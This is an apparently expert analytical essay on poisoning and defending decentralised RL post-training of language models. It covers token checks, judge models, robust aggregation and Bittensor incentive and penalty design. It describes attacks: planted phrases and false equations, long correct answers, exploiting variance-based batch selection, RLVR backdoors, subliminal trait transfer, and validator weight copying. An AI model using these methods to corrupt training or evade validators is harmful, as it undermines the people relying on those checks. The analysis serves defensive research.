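The check caught every rollout with the stray phrase but only 21.5% of those with the false equation. The stray phrase starts with "All", which is a very unlikely first word for a solution to a word problem. After "2 + 2 =", the likely next tokens are the ten digits, so 5 will nearly always be among the model's top 50. One wrong digit in a 200-token answer would not affect grail's 10th-percentile test either.

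The check also assumes that honest workers never sample outside the top 50 tokens. If they sample from the whole vocabulary, and the tokens outside the top 50 have a combined probability of 0.1% at each position, an honest 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Blagoev and colleagues suggest closing the remaining gap with shared seeds and reproducible arithmetic, but they did not implement either.

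### A second model as judge

Nodes with different models can't use the token check, so Blagoev and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to examine each step of an answer for errors and irrelevant content, write a short critique, and accept or reject the whole answer. A rejected answer gets a reward of 0, even if its final result is correct.

| Defence | Stray phrases caught | False equations caught |
|---|---|---|
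| Top-50 token check | 100% | 21.5% |
| Judge model | 91.7% | 95.2% |

These rates overstate the judge's effectiveness, because GRPO enlarges the advantage of the poisoned answers that get through. Suppose an attacker submits six poisoned answers in a group of twelve, and the judge catches each one independently with 95.2% probability. At least one gets through in about a quarter of such groups. If exactly one does, it is the only success in its group, and its advantage is 3.32 instead of the 1 it would have if all six got through. Averaged over all groups, the judge removes about 85% of the total advantage the poisoned answers would otherwise receive.

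The judge also refused some honest answers. Suppose three of twelve honest answers are right and the judge refuses one of those three. That answer's advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.45, so training discourages a correct solution. If only one answer is right and the judge refuses it, the group provides no signal. Blagoev and colleagues report that the judge made learning less efficient.

They had to set up the judge carefully. It did very badly when it always took its most probable token, and it let too many attacks through when it could choose from a wider range of tokens. It also did poorly on some tasks without a written criticism. They had it give a yes-or-no verdict instead of a score because the honest models' first attempts were mostly gibberish, and a well-written poisoned answer would have ranked far above them.

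Writing criticisms also takes a lot of computation. A token from an 8-billion-parameter judge takes about five times as much as one from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. A 200-token criticism therefore takes about as much computation as a 1,070-token policy answer, and the judge followed three candidate criticisms at once. With a 32-billion-parameter policy, the same judge would add relatively little computation, but it would have to find errors in the reasoning of a much larger model.

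In the version published in July 2026, the token check does not stop the false equation, and that attack still succeeded up to iteration 50 with the judge in place. The abstract nevertheless states that the defences prevent every attack except the one with long answers. In an earlier post, the same team wrote that they had not managed to use the judge successfully on code, because code is hard to assess.

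No attacker in these experiments tried to deceive the judge, and Blagoev and colleagues leave that to future work. The omission is serious because *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that even strong judge models accept some answers with trivial content. Detection may not help much either, since the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites tests in which three detection methods missed 40–100% of attacks on judges.

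### Defences that failed

Blagoev and colleagues tested GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from a reference model at weights of 0.01 and 0.1. It gave minimal protection against the model learning a strange phrase, and it slowed honest learning.

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the phrase has six tokens, and training raises the probability of each from 0.001 to nearly 1. The log-probabilities rise by about 41 in total, or 0.2 per token in a 200-token answer. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.02, while a poisoned answer's advantage is usually 1 or more. A penalty large enough to counter that advantage would also stop the model from learning the task.

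They also let each model judge incoming answers itself, which would avoid using a second model. At first the models rarely produced a readable verdict, and later they accepted everything. Training rewarded them for high-scoring answers but gave no feedback on whether an accepted answer was poisoned, so accepting every answer earned the most reward.

In another test, the models rewrote incoming answers before learning from them. They sometimes removed the unwanted text and sometimes copied it. Blagoev and colleagues would ideally give each token its own reward, so that a model could learn the solution without the insertion. But whatever assigned those rewards would already have to be very good at the task.

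### Why long correct answers are hardest to stop

The long-answer attack adds nothing false or irrelevant, so a judge that looks for errors has nothing to flag. The required model wrote each answer, so neither the token check nor a proof such as TOPLOC would show that the attacker selected them.

The attack had a limited effect in these experiments. Raising the maximum length from 1,024 tokens to 1,280 or 1,536 did not make the honest models' answers much longer. In a run like INTELLECT-2, answers have far more room to grow, and the token-averaged loss gives long answers more weight.

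One remedy is a length penalty like INTELLECT-2's 0.0003 per token, which subtracts 0.3 from the reward of an answer 1,000 tokens too long. Its effect on the advantage depends on the rest of the group. The examples below use groups of twelve in which all other answers have the requested length.

| Group | Long answers' advantage without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct answers 1,000 tokens too long, three other correct answers, six wrong | +1 | +0.63 |
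| Three correct answers 100 tokens too long, nine other correct answers | 0 | −1.73 |
| Six correct answers 1,000 tokens too long, six wrong | +1 | +1 |

In the first group, training still reinforces the long answers, and would do so until they were about 2,200 tokens too long. In the second group, every answer is right and only their length differs, so the penalty works well. Dividing by the standard deviation turns even a small gap in reward into a large advantage.

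The length penalty has no effect in the third group, which is the kind a vertical attacker can submit. When half of a group has one reward and half has another, the advantages are +1 and −1 regardless of the size of the gap, so the penalty could matter only if it stopped a long correct answer from scoring better than a wrong one. That happens when the correct answer is 3,333 tokens over its target. The experiments limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so none could have been that long.

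This penalty worked slowly even without a known attack. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the INTELLECT-2 training run ended before the model had learned to keep to its requested lengths. A larger penalty would work faster but would discourage long reasoning on hard problems. An organiser could instead compare each worker's answer lengths with other workers' on the same prompts, or assign the random numbers so that workers can't choose among their answers.

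### Related attacks in 2026

All these results come from models with at most 3 billion parameters and from simple tasks with short answers. Larger models might detect a planted error more easily, or might learn it from fewer examples.

Most related work from 2026 studies other ways to attack training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites these attacks but sets them aside because it assumes a trusted compute provider. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training data instead of the rollouts. By poisoning less than 2% of the data, they planted a trigger that reduced safety performance by an average of 73% without harming performance on ordinary tasks. Checks on workers would not help against this attack, because honest workers would generate the harmful rollouts themselves. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy,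 Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor from a machine that held only some of the model's layers.

Blagoev and colleagues also raise the possibility of poisoned rollouts that contain no unwanted text. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends this from simple preferences to learned skills and backdoors, in models that share the same base. Workers in an open run usually share a base model. However, those experiments trained a student directly on a teacher's text, and it is unclear how well the effect would survive GRPO and the checks on which model wrote each answer.

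A judge can also pass a trait on to the model it scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained models of 1 and 1.7 billion parameters to write lists of numbers or invented syllables. The judge was the same base model with an added preference for one animal, and it scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. In 17 of 46 valid set-ups, the trained model's preference moved towards the judge's animal, although the model received only scores. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%.

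Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. This supports using a Llama judge for Qwen models, although a judge that only accepts or rejects answers may transfer less than one that scores them by probability.

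## Keeping rare successes when outliers are removed

Poisoned answers that score 1 give an organiser reason to distrust unusual successes, but on a hard task the policy has little else to learn from. Suppose a filter discards any rollout whose reward is more than three standard deviations from its group's average. If one answer in a group of sixteen is correct, it is 3.87 standard deviations above the average, so the filter removes it. The fifteen remaining failures all have the same reward and provide no training signal. If two answers are correct, each is only 2.65 standard deviations above the average, and the filter keeps both. The filter removes correct answers exactly when they make up less than a tenth of the group.

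Blagoev and colleagues rejected this kind of filter for decentralised GRPO because it "mistakenly correlates reward variability with attack attempts".

### Robust rules at a 1% success rate

Aggregation rules can make the same mistake with whole workers. Suppose the policy solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and each of 20 honest workers sends one group of 16 rollouts. The chance that a worker has at least one success is

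$$1-0.99^{16}\approx 0.149$$

About three of the 20 workers therefore have a success. The other 17 produce a zero update, because every advantage in an all-wrong group is zero. Suppose the three successful workers all propose a change of 1 to some parameter, and the trainer allows for four Byzantine workers although there are none.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 |
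| Trimmed mean, dropping 20% from each end | 0 |
| Geometric median | 0 |
| Krum | 0 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 16 updates | 0 |
| Centred clipping, one pass from 0 with τ = 0.5 | 0.075 |

The median is zero because most of the values are zero. The trimmed mean drops the four largest values, which include all three successes. Krum selects an update with close neighbours, so it picks one of the 17 identical zeros, which contains no learning signal. The number of successful workers varies, though, and in about 17% of rounds it is five or more, so the trimmed mean keeps a little of the signal.

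A worker needs 69 rollouts before it is more likely than not to have a success:

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.99}\approx 69$$

At a success rate of 0.1%, each worker needs 693 rollouts. Even the 69 rollouts needed at 1% is optimistic for the median, because successful workers don't all push a parameter in the same direction. If only 70% of them push it upwards, the median stays at zero until about 71% of workers have a success, which takes around 125 rollouts each. Attackers can also raise the requirement by sending only failures. If four of the 20 workers do this, more than ten of the 16 honest workers must have a success, which takes about 98 rollouts each.

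INTELLECT-2 and grail average their rollouts, so they don't lose rare successes to outlier removal. Adding a robust aggregation rule to such a run might discard them.

### Why medians are biased

The median can differ from the mean when a distribution is heavily skewed, as it is for rewards that are nearly always 0 and occasionally 1. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* gives a smoother example, a distribution with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its median is about 1.26, so the median is 16% too low however many workers there are. The paper proves that on some simple problems ordinary averaging converges while the coordinate-wise median, geometric median and Krum do not, even if every worker is honest.

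More data per worker reduces the bias, because averages are less skewed than single samples. Yin and colleagues measure the asymmetry of a quantity X with mean μ by its absolute skewness:

$$\gamma=\frac{\mathbb E|X-\mu|^3}{\mathrm{Var}(X)^{3/2}}$$

For a reward of 0 or 1, the absolute skewness γ is 1 at a success rate of 50% and 9.9 at 1%. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) writes the extra term in the median's error bound as σγ/b, where σ is the standard deviation of one sample and b is the number of samples per worker. Divided by the success rate, this term is 1/b at 50% and 98/b at 1%. Ignoring constants, each worker would need 10 rollouts to reduce the term to a tenth of the success rate at 50%, and 980 at 1%.

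An update can also be unusual because a worker has seen different data. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) study language-model agents that each hold part of the evidence for a question and pass their internal states to a coordinator. They observe that "an honest specialist can be an outlier precisely because it saw information" that the others lacked. In their tests, removing a specialist with essential evidence changed 10 of 21 answers that had been correct. These agents were answering questions, not training a model, but a worker that finds the only solution to a hard problem is in a similar position.

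### Measurements of the loss

The clearest measurements come from image classification. In *Learning from History*, 16 honest workers trained on handwritten digits, each using one image per step. Each digit was half as common as the one before. The median-based rules and Krum reached only about 75% accuracy, which is the share of the two most common digits. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean were not limited to that level. However, a trimmed mean protects rare cases only if they are more common than the fraction it trims, and in the example with a 1% success rate, successes were too rare to meet that condition.

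In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) ran a similar test with 20 honest workers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Rule | Workers have similar data | Workers have different data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 |

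The lower scores correspond to learning the two or three most common digits and ignoring the rest.

No published experiment seems to measure this loss in reinforcement learning with sparse rewards. Fang and colleagues report good scores for robust rules on CartPole and LunarLander when there is no attack. But CartPole gives a reward for every step that the pole stays up, and LunarLander also gives frequent feedback, so nearly every worker has something to contribute. Any estimate of the loss for a language model on hard problems is therefore a prediction from arithmetic and from experiments on images.

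### Filters meant for efficiency

INTELLECT-2 and grail do discard honest rollouts, but to avoid wasting computation, not to stop attackers. Their filters affect rare successes in different ways.

Both runs drop groups in which every answer has the same reward. This removes no rare successes, since a group with one success has varied rewards. But at a 1% success rate, workers must generate about 6.7 groups of sixteen for each one the trainer can use, so filling INTELLECT-2's batch of 256 groups would take about 27,600 rollouts instead of 4,096. Jaghouar and colleagues consider the extra generation convenient because it gives more volunteers' machines something to do.

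INTELLECT-2's difficulty filter ran before training. In a trial with a 7-billion-parameter model, rewards barely improved on the full set of maths problems, but improved significantly once Jaghouar and colleagues kept only the problems that the model had solved in one to four of eight attempts. They then used the same model to filter INTELLECT-2's problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of failing all eight attempts, so a filter with these limits removes nearly all sparse-reward problems. The 32-billion-parameter model that INTELLECT-2 trained might have solved some of those problems, either from the start or as it improved.

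grail ranks the groups that remain. According to Templar Research, the ranking combines reward per token with the variance of the advantages within the group, and the trainer keeps only the top fraction. If those advantages are already divided by the group's standard deviation, their variance is 1 in every group and has no effect on the ranking. If not, the variance is 0.25 for a group that is half right and 0.06 for a group with one success in sixteen. With answers of equal length, the second group also has only an eighth of the reward per token. The ranking therefore places rare successes near the bottom, although GRPO would have given each of them a very large advantage.

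### Exploiting a preference for varied groups

A group with half right and half wrong answers has the highest possible reward variance. A vertical attacker can also teach unwanted content best with this mixture, so a preference for high variance selects the attacker's most effective groups. The attacker can use genuine failures for the wrong half instead of writing nonsense. On a problem with a 30% success rate, about 27 genuine attempts yield eight correct answers, which the attacker can upload with eight of the failures. All sixteen would pass a check of which model wrote them.

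grail's trainer uses only about a quarter to a third of its rollouts, so if 10% of the groups are malicious and all of them rank high enough to be kept, they make up 30–40% of the batch. Choosing at random among all groups with varied rewards would keep the malicious share lower, but the batch would contain less training signal per rollout.

Dropping equal-reward groups before applying a robust rule removes the zeros that made the median zero, but it can also leave Byzantine workers in the majority. Suppose four of the 20 workers are Byzantine. At a 1% success rate, only 2.4 of the 16 honest workers have a success on average, while the attackers can always submit groups with varied rewards. The attackers then supply about 63% of the remaining updates, and no robust rule can withstand a Byzantine majority.

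### Keeping the successes, and what it costs

Returning to the plain mean is dangerous when workers send numerical updates. In simulations by Maity and Mitra, a corruption fraction of 0.001 made the averaged estimate unusable. The danger is smaller when the trainer computes the gradients itself.

**Verifying successes.** When the trainer has the rollouts, it is usually best to check a surprising success instead of discarding it. This takes little computation because successes are rare. At a 1% success rate, a batch of 4,096 rollouts contains about 41 successes. If verifying an answer takes a fifth to a third as much computation as generating it, checking all 41 adds at most 0.33% to the computation used for generation. The check should cover both the reward and whether the required model sampled the text. An attacker can still pass it by submitting genuine answers selected for their content.

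Using a judge model to look for unwanted content rejects more good solutions. Blagoev and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter judge accepted only about 75% of good solutions taken from the dataset. If it accepted rare successes at the same rate, it would discard about a quarter of them.

Verification also needs a standard of correctness, which preferences don't provide. *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (2026) compares a community that sincerely distrusts medical institutions with an attacker who spreads misinformation. Their updates may be indistinguishable, and the paper states that no existing method handles this. It suggests using a few trusted contributors to define a safe region for updates. When rewards are sparse, those contributors may have no successes either. At a 1% success rate, three contributors with 16 rollouts each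 would have no successes in 62% of rounds.

An update from a success on a hard problem can look like an outlier among updates from easy ones, so comparisons should use workers who answered the same prompt. The median within one prompt would still be zero, because most workers have no successes, so the comparison should also check for implausibly many successes. If the true success rate is 1%, an honest worker has at least one success in 15% of groups of sixteen answers, at least two in 1.1%, and at least three in 0.05%. A validator could accept groups with one or two successes and examine those with more. The attacker's group, with half its answers right, would be very conspicuous. This method reduces the variety of prompts, since 4,096 rollouts cover only 13 prompts instead of 256 if all 20 workers answer each prompt sixteen times.

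**Averaging over time.** Worker momentum with β = 0.9 covers roughly the last ten rounds, or 160 rollouts per worker in this example. About 80% of workers would have had a success in that time. Keeping a record of which worker sent what also has a theoretical advantage. *Learning from History* proves that methods without such a record can be left with a permanent error proportional to the Byzantine share and the noise variance. But if different workers can be Byzantine in each round, the same limit applies to every method. Momentum therefore offers little protection against an attacker who keeps opening new accounts. A history can also count against honest workers, as it did in Zheng and Chen's test of a filter based on past updates.

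Larger batches, which give each worker more rollouts per update, avoid the problem of outdated gradients. If 20 workers shared all 4,096 rollouts in a single update, each would have about 205, and at a 1% success rate, 87% of the workers would have at least one success. With eight updates of 512 rollouts, 23% would have one in each update. However, the single large batch gives one update instead of eight from the same data. Karimireddy and colleagues warn that larger batches do not help if the workers' data differ systematically, because a worker that never sees a rare case cannot contribute to learning it.

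An organiser could assign the extra rollouts to the problems that need them. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) proposes dividing a fixed number of rollouts unevenly among questions, because moderately difficult ones usually give a useful signal with fewer attempts.

Bucketing workers before taking the median also enlarges the batches. Buckets of five would contain 80 rollouts each, and 55% of honest buckets would contain at least one success. But one Byzantine worker can corrupt a whole bucket, so the share of corrupted buckets can be five times the share of Byzantine workers. Even the median's basic guarantee would then require fewer than 10% of workers to be Byzantine. Keeping the successes would require an even smaller share, because Byzantine workers can set their buckets' values to zero.

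**Capping influence.** Centred clipping kept half the signal in the example with three successes, and it matched the plain mean in the image tests. But it applies the same cap to honest and Byzantine workers, and most honest workers have nothing to send. With four Byzantine workers out of 20, the honest successes contribute about 0.06 on average, while the attackers can contribute 0.1 in the opposite direction. At a 1% success rate, a cap is therefore safe only if the trainer has already verified the successes behind each update.

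## Scoring, staking and penalties for contributors

Checks can keep bad rollouts out of a batch, but they don't give anyone a reason to contribute good ones. Some open runs therefore pay workers in tokens, a tradable digital currency, with the payment depending on the results of the checks. This attracts people who would not volunteer, including some who want to be paid without doing the work.

On Bittensor, several validators jointly decide what each worker has earned. Bittensor weights their votes by stake, meaning the tokens that a validator and its supporters have locked up. If each validator had one vote, a single operator could open enough accounts to outvote everyone else, because accounts cost almost nothing. With votes weighted by stake, an operator who spreads 1,000 tokens over many accounts still has only 1,000 tokens' worth of votes. The malicious fraction that the system can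 tolerate is therefore a share of the stake, which an attacker has to buy.

### How Yuma consensus turns scores into pay

Bittensor consists of subnets, each with its own task, and grail was one of these subnets. Every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes, the blockchain runs an algorithm called Yuma consensus on each subnet. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes the calculation.

1. Each validator i gives each worker j a weight W_ij for the value of its work. A validator's weights add up to 1.
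2. For each worker, the chain finds the highest weight that validators with at least a share κ of the stake support. κ is normally one half, so this is a median weighted by stake.
3. The chain lowers every weight above that median to the median. It leaves lower weights alone, whereas a coordinate-wise median ignores extremes on both sides.
4. It multiplies each clipped weight by the validator's share of the stake, S_i, adds up the results for each worker, and pays workers in proportion to their totals.

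In symbols, the consensus weight and a worker's total are

$$\overline W_j=\max\Big\{w:\sum_{i:\,W_{ij}\ge w}S_i\ge\kappa\Big\},\qquad R_j=\sum_i S_i\min(W_{ij},\overline W_j)$$

Suppose validators A and B are honest, while validator C secretly owns worker Z and gives it all of its weight.

| | Stake | Worker X | Worker Y | Worker Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator A | 40% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Validator B | 35% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
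| Validator C | 25% | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Consensus weight | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Share of pay without clipping | | 41.5% | 26.0% | 32.5% |
| Share of pay with clipping | | 53.6% | 32.1% | 14.3% |

Only A, with 40% of the stake, supports a weight of 0.6 for X. A and B together hold 75% and both support at least 0.5, so the consensus weight is 0.5. Only C supports a weight above 0.1 for Z. Clipping cuts Z's share by more than half, but Z still gets more than the 10% that both honest validators thought it deserved. The chain can lower C's score for Z, but it doesn't raise C's zeros for X and Y.

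Validators earn money by supporting workers who turn out to be well paid. A validator's bond is its share of the clipped support for a worker, and it earns that share of an equal-sized pool for validators. C has a quarter of the stake but would get only 3.6% of this pool, because it supported only Z. C's income would fall to that level gradually, because the chain moves bonds only 10% of the way to their new values each time. Bittensor calls this penalty slashing, but in these formulas C loses income and keeps its deposit.

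### What share of the stake breaks it

If C had 51% of the stake, A and B would no longer have the half needed to give X or Y a consensus weight above zero, so Z would get all the workers' pay.

An attacker who starts with less than half the stake can still gain a majority, because rewards add to stake and a coalition that earns more than its share of new tokens gradually gains votes. Bittensor simulated this with 512 participants, 64 of them validators, and found that disagreement among honest validators makes the attack easier. When their scores vary by 40% of the average, a coalition with 40% of the stake can eventually gain a majority if its workers do at least 30% of the useful work. To keep a 60% honest majority, honest workers must do 60% of the useful work when validators agree perfectly, 67% when scores vary by 20%, and 73% when they vary by 40%. Bittensor reports that scores typically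 vary by 20–40% in practice.

Changing κ does not solve the problem. A lower value lets smaller coalitions set the consensus, while a value of 0.6 gives no protection unless at least 60% of the stake is honest. According to Bittensor's *kappa*, only the network's central governance can change κ, not the owner of a subnet.

### Copying other validators' weights

Yuma consensus pays validators for agreeing with the majority of the stake, whether or not the majority is right, so validators can earn rewards by copying published weights. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes validators who waited for the others' weights, computed the stake-weighted median, and submitted it as their own. Without evaluating anything, they earned more per token than any honest validator, because an honest evaluation sometimes differs from the consensus.

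Copying also weakens penalties for workers. Suppose ten validators have equal stakes, but only one still checks rollouts while the others repeat an old consensus. If that validator catches a worker cheating and gives it a weight of zero, the worker loses only about a tenth of its pay.

The main countermeasure is to hide weights until they are out of date. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains that the chain encrypts each validator's weights and nobody can decrypt them until Drand, a public randomness network, releases the key. The delay is a whole number of 72-minute rounds, one by default. In earlier versions, validators had to reveal their own weights, so they could look at everyone else's first and withhold theirs if revealing them would hurt. Automatic release prevents this. As of October 2025, the documentation listed the whole feature as off by default.

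Hiding weights works only if workers' performance changes during the delay. If the best worker an hour ago is still the best, copying old weights is nearly as good as evaluating the workers again, and Bittensor concedes that nothing can then prevent copying. A longer delay makes copies less accurate, but it also means an honest validator's discovery takes effect later.

### Who holds the stake

A rule based on stake gives little protection if a few people hold most of the stake. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed daily records of 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. On the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. On over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a 51% majority.

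These percentages partly reflect the many wallets that belong to workers, who don't need a large stake. Among validators alone, the richest 1% still held a median of 66%. One person can also own several wallets, so the records may understate the concentration.

Lui and Sun also found that workers' pay correlated more strongly with stake (roughly 0.5–0.8 on most subnets) than with performance scores (0.1–0.3). They conclude that the network rewards wealth more than quality. That worry is reasonable, but the Yuma formulas don't include a worker's own stake, and workers may have large stakes because they were well paid.

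Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile, which in their data raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. However, a rich holder could avoid the cap by splitting tokens among many wallets, which is the problem that stake was supposed to solve. Counting the square root of each stake, a milder option that they also tested, has the same weakness. Splitting 100 tokens equally among four wallets would raise the holder's votes from 10 to 20. Lui and Sun applied the changes to existing wallets, so their results do not show how holders would respond.

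The data end the day before Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens among subnets, and the concentration may have changed since. FalconX's *State of Bittensor*, published after Covenant AI's exit in April 2026, counts 128 subnets and estimates that holders have staked only about 20% of circulating tokens to them. If few tokens back a subnet, an attacker needs fewer to control it. The report's author owns a business that follows these subnets.

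Control of the network may also depend on more than formal voting rules. When Covenant AI left, its founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Jacob Steeves keeps effective control over the three-person group that manages network upgrades, according to The Block. Steeves disputed that he had abused his position, and announced a plan to tie ownership of a subnet to tokens its team has locked up, which would warn investors if the team prepared to leave.

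### Gauntlet

Some subnets reward policy updates instead of rollouts. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, which scored contributors to an open pretraining run on Bittensor. Pretraining is the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Workers send compressed updates, and a validator tries an update Δ_p on its own copy of the model:

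$$\text{score}_p=L(\theta,D)-L(\theta-\beta\Delta_p,D)$$

Here L is the loss on a random sample of text D, and β is a small step size. A positive score means the update improved the model. Scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validator uses them only to rank the workers it has just tested. It then uses these rankings to update each worker's long-term rating, as in competitive games.

A worker could earn a good score by copying someone else's update or submitting the same update from several accounts. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns different text to each account. The validator checks whether the update reduces the loss more on the assigned text than on other text, and keeps a running average of each account's results, scored +1 for yes and −1 for no. This average drifts above zero for honest workers but stays near zero for copiers, who earn little because the final score is the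 average multiplied by the rating.

Quicker checks cover late, missing and malformed updates, and workers whose models are out of sync. Each failed check multiplies the running average by 0.75, so five in a row would reduce it to 24% of its starting value.

In a run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the validator could test only five workers per round, while the 15 with the highest scores supplied the updates. If it picked those five at random, at least two-thirds of the updates entered the model without a loss test. Lidin and colleagues scaled all updates to the same length to limit the damage, but acknowledge that malicious behaviour the score does not detect would still get through. They also let the validator with the most stake choose the 15 workers, so its choices directly affected training, without the protection of a median.

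The incentives seem to have increased useful work. During the first half of the run, the model learned faster per round than a conventionally trained model with 15 workers that each processed the default amount of data. The final models scored about the same on three standard tests. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports using Gauntlet again for a 72-billion-parameter model.

The loss test is hard to use in reinforcement learning because measuring a change in the success rate requires many thousands of new rollouts, while measuring the loss takes one pass over existing text. grail therefore pays contributors by the number of their rollouts that pass its checks.

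### The fourth power of output

If c_i is the number of valid rollouts from worker i, grail's payment rule is

$$\text{pay}_i\propto\left(\frac{c_i}{\sum_k c_k}\right)^4$$

Templar Research chose this rule to make workers increase their output and to discourage them from splitting it among several accounts. If a worker divides its output equally between two accounts, its raw score falls to

$$2\times\left(\frac12\right)^4=\frac18$$

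of what it was. With ten accounts, it falls to a thousandth.

Proportional pay would be enough to remove any direct gain from splitting, because two halves would earn as much as the whole. With any exponent above 1, splitting reduces total pay. The table shows how much further the fourth power goes, using the 7,000 rollouts per window of grail's most productive worker and the 128 of a single card running the standard software.

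| Exponent | Raw score left after splitting in two | Pay for 7,000 rollouts relative to pay for 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55 to 1 |
| 1.2 | 87% | 122 to 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 2,991 to 1 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 8.9 million to 1 |

Together, fifty-five small workers would produce slightly more rollouts than the large one but receive about 0.0006% of the pay, so they would have little reason to stay.

Operators would earn more by combining. Suppose three operators each produce 1,000 rollouts, and each gets a third of the pay. If two of them submit their work through one account, its raw score is 16 times the third operator's. The pair then gets 94% of the pay, or 47% each, and the third gets 6%. The rule is designed to stop one party from posing as many, but it also rewards operators for pooling their work in a single account. The validators can't tell whether a large account is one efficient operator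 or a pool, and whoever runs the pool can decide which of its members' answers to submit.

The rule also does little to stop the largest worker from splitting its work between accounts. Actual pay depends on a worker's share of all the raw scores. In competition with ten small workers, the large one gets nearly 100% of the pay with one account. It would still get more than 99.99% with two accounts of 3,500 rollouts each, because the small workers' scores are so low. Splitting would cost the operator less than a thousandth of a per cent of its income, and could keep one account safe if validators banned the other.

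Concentration also affects training, because an organiser who hoped to limit the damage from any one bad worker could end up depending on a single worker for half the rollouts. If that worker went offline, the run would lose half its data, and if it turned malicious, the other workers could not outvote it under any robust aggregation rule that counted rollouts. Weight copying also becomes easier when one worker gets nearly all the weight for hours at a time.

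Gauntlet squares a quality score instead of raising a count to the fourth power. Splitting a worker's hardware between two accounts may not halve the score of each. The two accounts together earn more than one whenever each keeps more than 71% of the original score, since 2 × 0.71² is just over 1. Lidin and colleagues showed that a worker with twice the data gets a clearly better rating, but they did not show that the gap is large enough to make splitting unprofitable.

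Paying by count can also affect which answers workers submit. A worker could finish more answers per window by abandoning any that run long and starting again. Every submitted token would come from the required model, but the batch would contain too few long answers. The worker would lose nothing if the abandoned attempts took less time than finishing them would have.

### When a penalty deters cheating

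A worker that cares only about money will cheat if the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Let g be the saving on each bad rollout, for example from using a smaller model, and F the total penalty if the worker is caught, including any deposit and future pay it loses. If validators inspect each rollout with probability q and recognise the problem with probability c, the chance of catching at least one of m bad rollouts is 1 − (1 − qc)^m. Cheating doesn't pay if

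$$F\left[1-(1-qc)^m\right]>mg$$

The table assumes that validators inspect 5% of rollouts and always recognise a bad one.

| Bad rollouts | Chance of being caught | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20g |
| 10 | 40% | 25g |
| 50 | 92% | 54g |
| 500 | Nearly 100% | 500g |

If a smaller model saves one cent per rollout, a 54-cent penalty is enough to deter a worker from submitting 50 bad rollouts. Larger uploads require larger penalties because the savings keep growing, while the chance of being caught can't exceed 100%. An organiser should therefore either scale the deposit with the amount a worker can submit at once, or limit uploads until the first check results are in.

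The inspections must be unpredictable. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that a worker has to be honest in every answer to be safe if it doesn't know which ones validators will inspect.

grail's penalty for failing the hidden-state check is a ban of about twenty windows. Whether that is enough depends on the payment rule. Suppose a small worker earns P per window honestly, and could double its output by cheating. If validators catch it, it loses that window's pay and the next twenty. With proportional pay, cheating gains it P if it succeeds, so a detection probability above 4.5% makes honesty the better choice. Under the fourth-power rule, doubling its output multiplies its pay by nearly 16, and the necessary probability rises to 42%. If cheating triples its output, the figures are 8.7% and 79%. The steep rule that discourages extra accounts thus gives small workers a much stronger reason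 to cheat.

Penalties in tokens also lose value when the token's price falls. MyToken's *Covenant AI Leaves Bittensor and the Ecosystem Takes a Hit* reported that grail's token fell by 68% after Covenant AI announced its exit. A fall of that size would have reduced a deposit worth 54 times the saving on a bad rollout to about 17 times that saving.

### Attackers who don't want the money

The inequality compares the penalty with a gain, g, of a few cents of computation. Someone who wants to corrupt the model gains whatever the corruption is worth to them. The organiser doesn't know that amount, and it may exceed any deposit that ordinary volunteers could afford.

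A deposit at least makes attacks that the checks can detect cost money. If validators inspect a tenth of the files and evict a worker after finding one bad file, each account gets an average of nine bad files into training. With a deposit of $100 per account, getting a hundred bad files into training would cost the attacker about $1,100. That cost might deter a vandal but not a well-funded competitor.

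If the checks can't recognise the attack, c is zero and so is the expected penalty, however large the deposit. A worker that submits genuine answers selected for their content may even profit. grail's payment rule offers little protection, because a saboteur that split into ten accounts would lose nearly all of its pay but could still generate as many rollouts.

### What wrongful penalties cost

If the checks wrongly fail an honest rollout with probability e, an honest worker expects to lose qeF per rollout, while a cheat expects to lose about qcF per bad rollout. Inspecting more rollouts or raising the deposit increases both losses in the same proportion. Penalizing cheats more without also penalizing honest workers more requires a better test, with a higher ratio of c to e.

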